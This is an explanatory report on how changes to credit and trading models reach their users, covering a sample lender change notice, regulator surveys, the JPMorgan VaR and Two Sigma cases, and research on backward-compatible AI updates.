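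Before putting a model into use, some of the Singapore banks checked that staff had learned its limits and how to use it appropriately. But this training can go out of date. A loan officer who learned in January that a score of 600 means a 5% risk will be wrong after a recalibration in June. MAS describes notices that suppliers send to banks about new versions, but none that a bank's modellers send to their colleagues. Banks may send such internal notices anyway, since a paper about good practice need not list everything they do.

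The override policy can go out of date in the same way. Suppose it lets the officer approve applicants who score as low as 580 if she records a reason. A score of 580 meant a default risk of about 9.5% before the change, but now it means about 17.4%. A policy that allowed exceptions "up to 20 points below the cut-off" would still be right, because the cut-off is now 620 and an applicant who scores 600 has the same 9.5% risk that an applicant who scored 580 had before.

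### A change notice for the 600-point score

The lender's notice could read as follows:

> Personal loan score: from Monday 1 June, approve at 620, not 600
>
> Borrowers are defaulting about twice as often as when we last set the risk table. We still calculate the score in the same way, so your screen will look the same, but every score now means more risk. A score of 600 used to mean a 5% chance of default and now means about 9.5%. The 5% level is now at 620.
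>
> Use 620 for all new personal loan applications and for open ones where the customer does not yet have a decision. Do not reopen loans you have already approved. If you make an exception and record your reason, the lowest score you may approve is now 600 instead of 580.
>
> The new figures already allow for the weaker economy, so please don't add a margin of your own. The score still understates the risk of people who changed jobs in the past six months, so check their payslips with care. We have seen few recent defaults above 700 and are less sure of the risk there. Do not use this score for business loans.
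>
> Questions: Priya Nair, credit models team, extension 4417

The instruction is in the heading because some officers will read no further. Without the sentence about open applications, two customers who both scored 610 could get different answers on the same day. The request not to add a margin is meant to stop conscientious officers from counting the downturn twice.

The notice doesn't cover how the analysts estimated the new risk or what the validators thought of it. Officers can call the extension to ask, and auditors can find both in the file.

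### Models that the supplier changes

The lender could write this notice because its own analysts had made the change. A bank that uses a general-purpose model first has to learn from the supplier that the model has changed.

Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in the latest UK survey and 53% of those that firms considered most important, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Generative AI made up 56% of all reported systems. These percentages mainly describe large firms, because ten respondents accounted for 43% of the systems and 62% of the most important ones.

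AI developers publish model cards, which describe a model's purpose, performance and limits, and system cards, which do the same for a product and its safeguards. They also publish release notes, which list what is new. Some developers sell dated versions of a model, which are meant to stay the same until an announced retirement date. The same model may also be available under an undated name, which the developer can switch to a newer version at any time.

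For a bank, the dated version is the most useful of these. It lets the bank record the exact version in its inventory and decide when staff move to a new model, at least until the developer retires the old one. The bank loses this control if employees use the developer's ordinary chat product, or if it buys software from a company that rents the model. With bought software, news of an update has to pass through two companies before it reaches the bank.

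A bank cannot learn from a model card how well the model will summarise complaints from the bank's own customers, even if the card includes general information, such as that the model sometimes invents facts or scores well on public reasoning tests. MAS, which gives this example, explains that the model may never have learned from such complaints, which are not public and may refer to services that only this bank offers.

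The more advanced banks in the Singapore review therefore built their own test sets, from past records or from summaries that experts wrote for the purpose, and could reuse them when a new version came out. Suppose a bank asks experts to judge a model's summaries of 200 complaints. The old version gets 170 right and the new one 178, so accuracy rises from 85% to 89%, and the bank could accurately say in a release note that the summaries are better. But the new version gets only 156 of the original 170 right, a compatibility score of about 92%, and fails on the other 14. If those 14 all concern joint accounts, it is much more important for staff to know about that problem than about the four-point gain.

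A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so the bank should run each version several times before attributing a difference to an update.

Developers' usage rules set out what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 did not allow customers to automate high-stakes credit decisions without human review. When output on matters such as loan approvals or investment advice went to consumers, Anthropic's policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review it and required disclosure that AI was involved. Both policies required human review, but neither is evidence that the model judges credit well or that a reviewer would notice its mistakes. Developers revise these rules, so a bank has to check the version in force.

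Users also include customers who consult a chatbot about their savings. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, found that only 40% of consumers realise they have no recourse after acting on advice from general-purpose AI (The Paypers, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026). The FCA has called on AI providers to introduce clear and consistent disclaimers.

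Most of the Singapore banks had a process for suppliers to notify them of new versions, but MAS observes that a supplier may not mention a change it considers immaterial. The supplier makes that judgment without knowing how the bank's staff use the output. Some banks responded by adding a contract clause that required notice of any upcoming change.

UK firms have the same complaint. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members from the authorities and industry discussed how little control firms may have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. The Bank says members' views are not those of their institutions, so the minutes show specialists' concerns, not how common the problem is. Lewis Silkin lists model updates and limits among the subjects now getting more attention in contract negotiations. Smaller banks may struggle to get the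 terms they want, since the three largest model suppliers account for 54% of the relationships firms reported.

Some firms think their records will have to change. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, reports that several participants considered the traditional approach to validation unsustainable for generative AI. That approach emphasises how a model turns inputs into outputs, and they wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring results. This could help users, because an employee can do more with a list of cases where an AI assistant failed than with an account of its architecture. But firms would have to keep the list up to date, and The Paypers reports that the FCA found some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

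### How well firms say they understand their AI

In 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms to describe their understanding of the AI technologies in their operations, whether developed in-house or bought. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported "partial understanding" and 34% "complete understanding". The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to third-party models.

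The survey had 118 respondents, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. About 100 of them used AI or planned to, so the 46% represents fewer than 50 firms. The question was also about the firm as a whole. If a firm's risk department fully understood a model but the loan officers using it did not, whoever completed the form would have had to decide which group to describe.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that having the right tools is weak evidence of understanding. Of the firms using AI, 81% had some method of explaining its output, most often a ranking of inputs by importance. Such a ranking might show a loan officer that missed payments lowered an applicant's score, but not that a score of 600 now means a 9.5% risk. While 57% of firms held users in the business area accountable for AI and its outcomes, often together with executives and developers, 34% claimed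 complete understanding.

The Bank of England and the FCA repeated the survey in 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. The mix of firms and the scope of the questions also changed between the two surveys. Participation was voluntary (Burges Salmon, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), so firms with more to say about AI may have been more likely to respond.

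Firms had blamed third-party models for their partial understanding. Those models have since grown from a third of reported uses to 39% of reported systems, so there is little reason to expect that understanding has improved. This comparison is uncertain because the sample changed.

### Staff who review loans in Germany

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed picture, based on interviews with people closer to the decision. It examines human review of German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. The researchers held a roundtable with 13 experts, then 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management and consulting to auditing and IT. The others included debt counsellors, researchers, and representatives of the credit agency SCHUFA and the financial supervisor BaFin.

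The researchers tailored their questions to each expert, so there is no single wording to compare with the British survey. They repeatedly asked about people's daily work, their understanding of the systems they used and their opinion of automation.

The lenders' systems gave color-coded recommendations, like a traffic light. Green meant front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red meant they should reject it. Yellow sent the application to a risk analyst, who could decide largely independently of the system. Interviewees said the recommendations came from fixed rules that reflected management's decisions and involved no machine learning. Yet some employees who worked closely with the system called it AI, while managers insisted it was not. Züger and colleagues were surprised that even some experts directly involved in lending significantly overestimated what such systems could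 do.

One loan adviser called a system an AI when it was apparently a set of rules, but he knew exactly where it failed. He described a customer who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment was enough to live on until then, but the system would count him as having no income and reject him. The adviser understood why a person had to look at the case, which mattered more for this customer than whether the adviser knew what technology the system used.

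The type of system matters more when the system is updated. If a manager changes one rule in a rule-based system, the bank can state exactly which applicants are affected, which is much harder after developers retrain a machine-learning model. An employee who confuses the two types will misjudge what an update could have changed. Züger and colleagues consider it essential for staff to know the difference, and they are probably right when it comes to understanding updates.

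HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of the project for a wider audience, warns that poor technical understanding could lead staff either to accept recommendations uncritically or to question them too much. This is plausible, but the study did not measure either effect. It also did not count how many employees misunderstood their system, and a percentage based on ten people from lenders would mean little. The team chose interviewees for their experience and expertise, so if some of them were confused about the system, less experienced staff may well be too.

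Even a good notice would have to be adapted for the staff at these lenders. A front-desk adviser who goes by the colour can't change the cut-off, because it is built into the system. She needs to know that more applicants will be rated yellow or red from 1 June, and that those who ask why have not necessarily done anything wrong. The risk analyst needs the figures because he has to decide how to assess borderline cases after the change.

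There may be nobody at a lender who can write both versions. HIIG reports that neither individuals nor institutions had a complete view of the automated process. Züger and colleagues suggest appointing someone to oversee the whole process and regularly share what they know with the people involved. That person could write the change notice, though the researchers did not test the idea.

### Whether anyone has understood the document

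When a firm reports having a user guide and its loan officers have signed forms for it, this shows only that the guide exists and that the officers received it. Neither the 2024 survey nor the German interviews tested whether staff had read their model's documentation or whether it changed their decisions.

The FCA found a similar gap in how firms communicate with customers. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), some firms assumed their AI's output was clear without testing whether different groups of consumers understood it. One firm that used AI to improve its replies to complaints did show the new wording to a sample of consumers before sending any, and they considered it clearer. That doesn't establish that they understood it, since people can misread a text they find clear.

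The lender could test its notice by asking loan officers, "An applicant scores 610 on 3 June. Do you approve the loan?" The correct answer is no, unless the officer has a reason for an exception and records it. An officer who remembers only that risk has gone up might still say yes.

The lender could then look at what officers do. In May they routinely approved applicants who scored between 600 and 619, but in June they should approve them only as rare exceptions. If an officer approves 35 of 40 such applicants in June without recording a reason, the notice has failed, even if she signed for it. The lender would still have to ask her whether she missed the notice, misunderstood it or decided to ignore it, because each needs a different remedy.

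## Two investigated model changes: JPMorgan and Two Sigma

A lender can find out within weeks whether its officers understood a model change, but at JPMorgan Chase and Two Sigma, people asked only after large losses who knew about a change and how they understood it. In 2012 JPMorgan, the largest US bank, switched to a risk model that its own reviewers had approved and that showed about half as much risk as the old one. At Two Sigma, an investment firm in New York, US authorities say an employee secretly altered at least 14 models already used to guide trades.

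These two cases show how a change to a model can mislead its users, but not how often this happens. Neither firm's models generated text, so the cases don't test language-model assistants.

### JPMorgan's limit and the new model

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose over a set period, at a stated level of confidence. A one-day VaR of $95 million at 95% confidence means the portfolio should lose less than $95 million on 19 out of 20 trading days.

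JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million, and its positions pushed the bank over its own limit of $125 million.

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described what happened next in a 300-page report in March 2013. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, approved an increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month. On 27 January the office began using a new model, which cut its VaR from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach without making the portfolio any safer.

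At the invented lender, the risk doubled without changing the score. JPMorgan's new model halved the risk figure for the same risk, so a limit of $95 million would now permit about twice the position it had permitted the week before. To hold the permitted risk steady, the bank would have had to cut the limit to about $47.5 million. If it believed the old model had overstated the risk, it could reasonably have chosen a higher limit, but that would have been a decision to let the traders take bigger positions.

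### Who proposed the model and who approved it

A task force of JPMorgan's managers published the bank's own account in January 2013. They traced the new model to a trader in the investment office who thought the existing one overstated the risk. He asked a mathematician who reported to him to build a replacement. New capital rules were also coming, so the bank had a legitimate reason to want a new model, but the mathematician's boss expected it to produce a lower risk figure. The mathematician had never built a VaR model, and the task force found that he did not get the support he asked for.

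The bank's Model Review Group, which was independent of the investment office, approved the model on 30 January for use from 27 January. Formally, this was the independent check that the 2011 US guidance, then in force, called for. But the office pressed the reviewers to hurry, and they did little back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with the portfolio's actual losses. They recorded that the office calculated VaR by hand on spreadsheets and that this was "error prone". The office promised to automate the work but never did.

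JPMorgan therefore had a written record of the model's main weakness months before anyone found a mistake in the model. The record was of little use to a trader or risk manager comparing the day's VaR with the limit, who could not have seen from either number that someone had pasted the data in by hand.

According to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate findings, the model's developer also ran it himself and uploaded the data manually. The OCC, the bank's regulator, called this "shocking". Validation offers little protection here, because mistakes in the data can happen after the reviewers have finished.

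According to the emails that the subcommittee published, Dimon approved the temporary limit, in reply to a message that mentioned the coming model, but the review group approved the model itself. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* makes a broader claim, that approval for the changes in how the bank measured risk went all the way up to Dimon. Senior executives received a forecast in January that the new model would cut the office's VaR by 44%, so anyone who had read it would not have been surprised by the fall.

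### The spreadsheet error

In May, as losses mounted, the bank's reviewers reexamined the model and found several mistakes. The most important affected the daily changes in two inputs: default rates inferred from market prices, and estimates of how closely defaults move together. The spreadsheet divided each change by the sum of the old and new values, when the mathematician had meant to divide it by their average.

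Intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

Spreadsheet: (new − old) / (new + old)

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change by the average of the two rates (105) gives the correct result, about 9.5%. The spreadsheet divides by their sum (210) instead, which gives about 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every change and made the market look half as volatile as it was. VaR rises roughly in proportion to volatility, so this error alone could halve the part of the estimate that depended on these inputs.

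The office's VaR halved, but the spreadsheet error may not explain the whole fall. The task force concluded that the error had probably muted volatility by a factor of two and lowered the VaR, but it did not calculate how much of the fall came from the error. The new model also used different methods from the old one, and the trader who commissioned it had expected those methods alone to lower the VaR.

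A user would have struggled to notice the mistake because the result looked normal. The office's average VaR under the new model was similar to the previous quarter's. An implausible result, such as a negative VaR or one of $6 billion, would have led someone to recheck the spreadsheet the same day.

### What managers, regulators and investors knew

| Date in 2012 | What happened | Who could see it |
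|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | The investment office's positions push the bank over its $125 million limit | Senior executives, and the OCC through routine risk reports |
| 27 January | The new model takes effect and the office's VaR halves | Traders, risk managers and senior executives, and the OCC through the same reports |
| 13 April | The bank's earnings release gives the office's average VaR for the first quarter as $67 million, without mentioning the new model | Investors see the figure but not the change |
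| 10 May | The bank withdraws the model, and its quarterly report gives the first-quarter average as $129 million | Investors |

According to Mother Jones, the bank sent the OCC reports showing hundreds of breaches of risk limits, but OCC officials told the Senate hearing they had concentrated on parts of the bank they considered riskier. When Senator Carl Levin asked one official whether the new risk measure should have been a red flag, the official agreed. The OCC could have asked in January why measured risk had halved while the portfolio was growing, but it did not follow up on the change.

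Investors had no such opportunity. They would have concluded from the figures published in April that the office's risk was about the same as in the previous quarter, although it had nearly doubled when measured with the old model.

The bank told the Senate investigators that no disclosure was required in the April release. That may be legally correct, because the rules on explaining a change in a published risk measure cover quarterly and annual reports, and the quarterly report in May did give the old model's figure. But the bank had abandoned the new model by May, so investors learned of the change only after it had failed. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* records a wider concern that the change in the office's VaR reporting may not have adequately disclosed the risks the bank faced.

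The later legal case does not settle whether JPMorgan should have mentioned the VaR model in April. According to a 2013 order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, the bank announced on 10 May that it had lost about $2 billion on trading since the start of the second quarter. In the report it filed that day, the bank called its disclosure controls effective. The SEC found that they were not, and JPMorgan paid it $200 million and admitted the facts. The case instead concerned how the bank valued the positions and how slowly problems reached the board's audit committee.

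Four months after withdrawing the model, JPMorgan revised its VaR method again, and according to Insider Monkey the bank's overall VaR fell by 20%. The fall may have been fully justified, but an outsider could judge that only if the bank published the old model's figure beside the new one for a few quarters.

### What the model change caused

The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The losses stayed hidden for a time because of the prices that traders put on their positions. Mother Jones cites the Senate finding that managers pressed traders to understate losses by about $660 million over several months. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* says the task force blamed errors in the new model for masking the losses. This is misleading, because VaR estimates what a portfolio could lose in future, not what it has already lost, so a correct model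 would not have fixed the traders' prices.

The losses themselves came from the trading strategy. The bank wanted the portfolio to tie up less capital. Selling positions would have been costly, so the traders bought others meant to offset them. The portfolio tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion by face value. It was then so large for its market that the bank could not get out quickly without pushing prices further against itself.

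The model change removed an obstacle to this growth. Under the old model, the office's VaR averaged $129 million for the quarter, against a limit of $95 million, so the office would have been in breach for much of that time. Someone would have had to keep approving exceptions, raise the limit or make the traders cut back. The subcommittee concluded that the new model let the office take on substantially more risk. The timing is consistent with this, since the traders built up much of the position in the eight weeks between 27 January, when the model came into use, and 23 March, when the office's head ordered them to stop.

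Yet a correct VaR might not have stopped them either. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels from January to April, on several measures. By early March, one measure that did not depend on the faulty model indicated that the portfolio could lose more than $6 billion in a year, close to what it did lose. The office's head of market risk thought the numbers looked like "garbage". Managers who disregarded that warning could easily have raised a VaR limit, as they had in January.

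The summary in JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides for investors, lists human failings first, calling the office's judgment, execution and escalation in the first quarter "poor". By the bank's corrected figures, about $1.4 billion of the loss fell in that quarter. The rest came after the trading had stopped, when no VaR figure could have kept the traders from building the position. The faulty model made a bad strategy easier to expand, but there is no sound way to calculate how much of the loss it caused.

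### How Two Sigma controlled its models

Two Sigma uses models to forecast the prices of shares and other instruments, and trades for its clients based on the forecasts. Much of this trading is automated, so a forecast often goes first to another program, and the human users are the people who supervise that program.

The SEC described the firm's controls in a January 2025 order. Modellers had to document any new model and get it approved. Small changes to a model already in use went through a lighter process, as they do at many banks.

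Two Sigma's weak point was that many employees could edit the database holding some of its models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model turns data into a forecast. An employee could change a parameter there without updating the approval document, which would then describe a model the firm was no longer running.

The SEC found that employees had identified the weakness by March 2019 and that the firm did not properly address it until August 2023. Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* reports that staff complained about numerous employees having "unfettered access".

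The firm tightened the procedure in June 2022, requiring modellers to file a ticket for each parameter change, which engineers then carried out. But the engineers did not review the changes. An engineer asked to change a parameter from 0.8 to 0.1 could do so correctly without knowing whether he had fixed a typing error or turned the model into a different one. The tickets recorded who had requested each change, which helps investigators afterwards, but they did not stop the changes.

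### Models that copied other models

The alleged changes began before the tickets and continued after them. In September 2025 the SEC sued the modeller, Jian Wu. It alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that between November 2021 and August 2023 he altered at least 14 models he had created or helped create. It also alleges that he told the firm the models produced unique forecasts when, after his changes, they effectively replicated those of other Two Sigma models.

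Copying does harm even when the copied model is good. For example, a hypothetical firm might average ten forecasts, giving each a tenth of the weight. If one model starts to copy another, the copied forecast gets a fifth of the weight, and the firm buys more of whatever that forecast favours.

The firm will also be overconfident in its forecasts. If two independent forecasts each have a typical error of 10 percentage points, their average has a typical error of about 7 (10 / √2), because independent errors partly cancel out. If the second forecast is a copy of the first, the error is still 10. A firm that believes the error is 7 will place larger bets than it should. This is consistent with the SEC's allegation that Two Sigma bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

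Some funds gained more than $400 million from the changes, while others lost about $165 million, which the firm repaid. Our Town Downtown's *Feds Seek to Seize UES Condo from Chinese Whiz after Indictment* gives Two Sigma's own figures as $450 million in gains, some of them in funds that employees invest in, and $170 million in losses. On either set of figures, the gains exceeded the losses by more than $230 million. This may have made the problem harder to see, because a manager who watched only the total would have seen extra profit and had little reason to investigate, even though some clients were losing money on trades the firm had never meant to make for them.

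Checking each model's accuracy separately might not have helped, because a model that copies an accurate model's forecasts will look accurate too. Someone has to compare the models' forecasts with each other to detect the copying.

Two Sigma paid a $90 million penalty and settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court has tested them.

### The case against the modeller

Prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day as the SEC's lawsuit. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The prosecutors allege that Wu changed model parameters after release, and that before release he had tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform.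 If the testing allegation is true, the approval document could have been misleading from the start. The prosecutors also allege that he made further changes to hide his conduct after the firm had discovered the scheme.

Wu's alleged motive was pay, and prosecutors put his inflated year-end compensation at about $23 million. In a December 2023 court petition, Wu gave his pay as $4.2 million for 2020 and $2.8 million for 2021, according to Mint.

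Wu filed that petition to identify employees he accused of defaming him. In it, he denied responsibility for the losses, blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, and claimed that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC's findings about the database make that last claim more plausible because they show that many people could have made such changes, but they don't show that the practice was common. Even if it was, that wouldn't explain why Wu would misstate what his models were doing, as the SEC alleges he did.

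It is also unclear how the firm caught him. Our Town Downtown reports that many people believe his downfall began in January 2023, when someone boasted anonymously about such pay on a Chinese social media site. Neither the SEC nor the prosecutors mention the post when announcing their charges. Accounts also differ on when the firm dismissed him. The U.S. Attorney's Office says 2024, while Caixin Global's *Chinese Ex-Employee of US Hedge Fund Two Sigma Faces Fraud Charges* (2025) says August 2023, after he had admitted making changes without approval. The firm may have suspended him that August and dismissed him later.

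Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Caixin Global writes that he reportedly returned to China in 2023. The SEC wants him to give up his gains with interest, pay a penalty and stay out of the investment advice business. Neither case appears to have reached a plea, trial or judgment by early December 2026, so the claims about what he did and why remain allegations.

### An approved change and a hidden one

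| | JPMorgan | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew of the change | Traders, reviewers, senior executives and the regulator | Allegedly the modeller, and from June 2022 the engineers who handled his tickets |
| State of the records | The approval described the spreadsheet work as "error prone" | The approval document no longer matched the live model |
| What users saw | A VaR half as large | Forecasts in the usual form |
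| What followed | The breach ended and the traders enlarged the portfolio | The firm traded on the forecasts |

A change notice could have helped JPMorgan's managers if it had stated that the VaR had halved because of a new calculation, that the traders had not reduced their positions, and that the old limit now allowed roughly twice as much risk on the old measure. Managers could still have ignored the notice, as they ignored other warnings, but they could not have mistaken the lower number for a safer portfolio. The notice would not have revealed the spreadsheet error, since nobody knew about it. To find that error, a wrong divisor, someone had to recalculate a single day's figures independently, which they could have done with a pocket calculator.

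At Two Sigma, only the person allegedly hiding the change could have sent an accurate notice. Better training for the trading supervisors would not have helped much, because everything they knew about the models came from outdated documents. The firm needed a check that did not depend on the modeller's honesty, such as a program that compares the parameters in use with the approved ones every night and reports any difference to someone outside his team.

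The invented lender could use both methods when it recalibrates. For the first month, its officers' screens could show the default risk under the old and new tables side by side, so for a score of 600 an officer would see 5% under the old table and 9.5% under the new one. A nightly comparison of the live table with the approved one would then detect any later change, including a number that an analyst typed into the wrong row by mistake.

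## Experiments on how users cope with an updated model

A recalibration changes the default risk assigned to each score, so a loan officer can follow it on a screen that shows the old and new risks side by side. Retraining or replacing a model is harder to explain because the new model may be wrong about different borrowers, and an officer who knows about the update may not know which ones. Researchers have studied this problem mostly through simulations and experiments with paid online participants.

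### How a better model can lead to worse decisions

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 loan applications right, and all ten errors concern self-employed applicants. An experienced officer has noticed this, so she assesses the self-employed herself and follows the model on everyone else. If her own assessments are always right, so are all 100 decisions. The lender then replaces the model with one that gets 94 applications right, but its six errors concern people who have just moved house. The officer keeps assessing the self-employed herself, which she no longer needs to do, and accepts the six new errors. Her correct decisions therefore fall from 100 to 94, even though the new model is more accurate.

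Much of the later research on this problem builds on *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). A workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She still trusts it on them, so she makes mistakes she would not have made with the old version.

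Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) explains that developers can easily overlook this because they usually judge an update by the model's accuracy alone. Accuracy improved in both examples.

### The compatibility score

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to users. An update is fully compatible if the new model gets right every case that the old one got right. Few updates manage this, so they measure how close an update comes:

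compatibility score = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model got right

Here is a small example with 100 loan applications:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The update raises accuracy from 80% to 85% by correcting 13 old errors and adding 8 new ones. The new model is right on 72 of the 80 cases the old model got right, so the compatibility score is 90%. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the score would be 85%, the same as the new model's accuracy, so 90% is only slightly better than chance.

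The score covers all users together and can overstate the harm to any one of them. An officer who already distrusted the old model on those eight cases, and checked them herself, is not harmed when the new model gets them wrong. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility for an individual user, which counts only the cases where she trusted the old model. A developer with thousands of users can rarely find out which cases those are for each user.

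Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that nobody can calculate the score without knowing the right answers. His example is sepsis, for which doctors have no agreed test. Lenders don't know whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so they can calculate the score only for the loans they made.

### Retraining with a penalty for new errors

During training, a program adjusts a model to reduce a total penalty for bad predictions. The usual penalty, L, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It ignores the previous model completely. Bansal and colleagues add a term:

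new penalty = L + λ × D

D equals L if the old model got the case right and zero if it did not. The developer chooses the weight λ. If a borrower repaid and the new model had put the chance of repayment at 60%, L is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The penalty stays at 0.51 if the old model was wrong about this borrower, but doubles to 1.02 if the old model was right and λ is 1. This has the same effect as counting such borrowers twice in the training data, so a lender could try it without new software.

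The researchers also tested a version that rewards the new model for imitating the old one's probabilities. Its drawback is that it also pushes the new model towards the old one's mistakes.

In tests by Bansal and colleagues, developers could generally make an updated model somewhat more compatible with the old one with little loss of predictive performance, but further increases in compatibility reduced performance more. Hatherley adds that a strong penalty for incompatibility could defeat the purpose of an update. For example, a lender that retrains its model because its customers have changed doesn't want the new model tied too closely to the old one.

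Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tried to improve the trade-off between an updated model's accuracy and its compatibility with the earlier version by giving extra weight to the kinds of case that a particular user handles. They tested this on records of students answering questions, treating each student as a user. In one dataset, the trade-off, measured across its full range, improved by an average of 23% over ten students. It improved by more than 300% for one student and got slightly worse for three. These were simulations, so nobody made decisions with the updated models.

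Personal versions would also raise a question of fairness for a lender, because the same applicant could get a different score depending on which officer handled the application.

### A game with an unreliable assistant

Bansal and colleagues studied what people do after an update by having online workers play a game of 150 rounds. In each round, the worker saw an object, such as a blue square, and an AI assistant labelled it defective or not defective. The worker could accept the label or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

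The researchers set the true labels at random, so nobody could become good at spotting defects. Workers could learn only when Marvin was wrong, for instance on all blue squares. Marvin was 80% accurate at first. A worker who accepted all its answers would then earn nothing on average, because in every 100 answers, 80 gains of 4 cents would cancel out 20 losses of 16 cents.

At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the errors stayed within the same category of object. Another group got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors; for example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. The remaining group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to label correctly.

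The table gives expected earnings per 100 rounds for a player who knew exactly where Marvin failed before the update. It assumes the worst incompatible update, in which every error is new.

| Situation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Compatible update, same habits | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update, same habits | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
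| Either update, accepts everything | 85 | 15 | $1.00 |
| Either update, has learned the new errors | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, a player who had learned Marvin's old errors would do worse than one who had learned nothing and accepted every label. Either update could add at most 20 cents per 100 rounds to an expert player's earnings, while a change in which cases Marvin got wrong could cost her $3 until she adapted.

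The real players did adapt, because they saw the result of every round. Even so, the group with the incompatible update did worse than players would have done with no update. Compatible updates improved results. The researchers describe players learning Marvin's errors until their performance stabilized, then doing worse after the update before stabilizing again.

The incompatible group may have struggled partly because the new errors were more complex. Before the update, the objects on which Marvin failed were defined by two features, such as colour and shape, and afterwards by three. The researchers had found that workers learn simpler patterns more easily. But complexity can't be the whole explanation, because the compatible update also moved from two features to three and left its players better off.

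The size of the loss depends on the penalty for accepting a wrong label. If that penalty were only 4 cents, the player in the table who kept her old habits would earn $2.00 after the worst incompatible update. She would still earn less than $3.20, but the loss would be much smaller than under the original payoffs. Lending is closer to the original payoffs, since a default usually costs far more than a good loan earns.

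The game also differs greatly from work at a bank in other ways. The players were not finance staff, they had no documents to check against Marvin's answer, and the experiment varied where the errors fell but not what players were told about the update. Loan officers might cope better because they know something about borrowers. But they might take much longer to relearn, because a borrower who should have been rejected may not default for a year, whereas a player lost 16 cents immediately after a mistake.

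### How compatible are retrained credit models?

Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates to a credit-risk model, with no users taking part. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

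| Type of credit-risk model | Area before | Area after | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Logistic regression, the traditional method for credit scores, adds up weighted facts about the borrower. After the update, it ranked 77 of 100 such pairs correctly, up from 72, but it misclassified 34 of every 100 borrowers the first model had classified correctly. The neural network improved more but was slightly less compatible with its earlier version. In a simulation of predicting deaths in hospital, one update's compatibility score was only 0.40.

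By this measure, the simulated credit updates were more disruptive than the game's update could have been. In the game, accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, so the new model made 15 errors per 100 cases. Even if all 15 were cases the old model had got right, the compatibility score would be 65/80, or 81%.

The score of 0.66 is not a good estimate of what lenders would get from their own retraining, however. The simulation's first model was unstable because it was trained on only 200 borrowers, and the second had 25 times as much data. A lender that adds a year's loans to the hundreds of thousands it already has would probably see far fewer decisions change. The simulation still gives lenders a reason to calculate the score when they retrain.

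### Recalibration that keeps the ranking

Recalibration can avoid most of this trouble. At the hypothetical lender, every borrower's odds of default doubled, so the order of borrowers stayed the same. The area under the ROC curve depends only on that order, so correcting the risk table does not change it. A validator who tracked only this measure would miss both the rise in risk and the correction.

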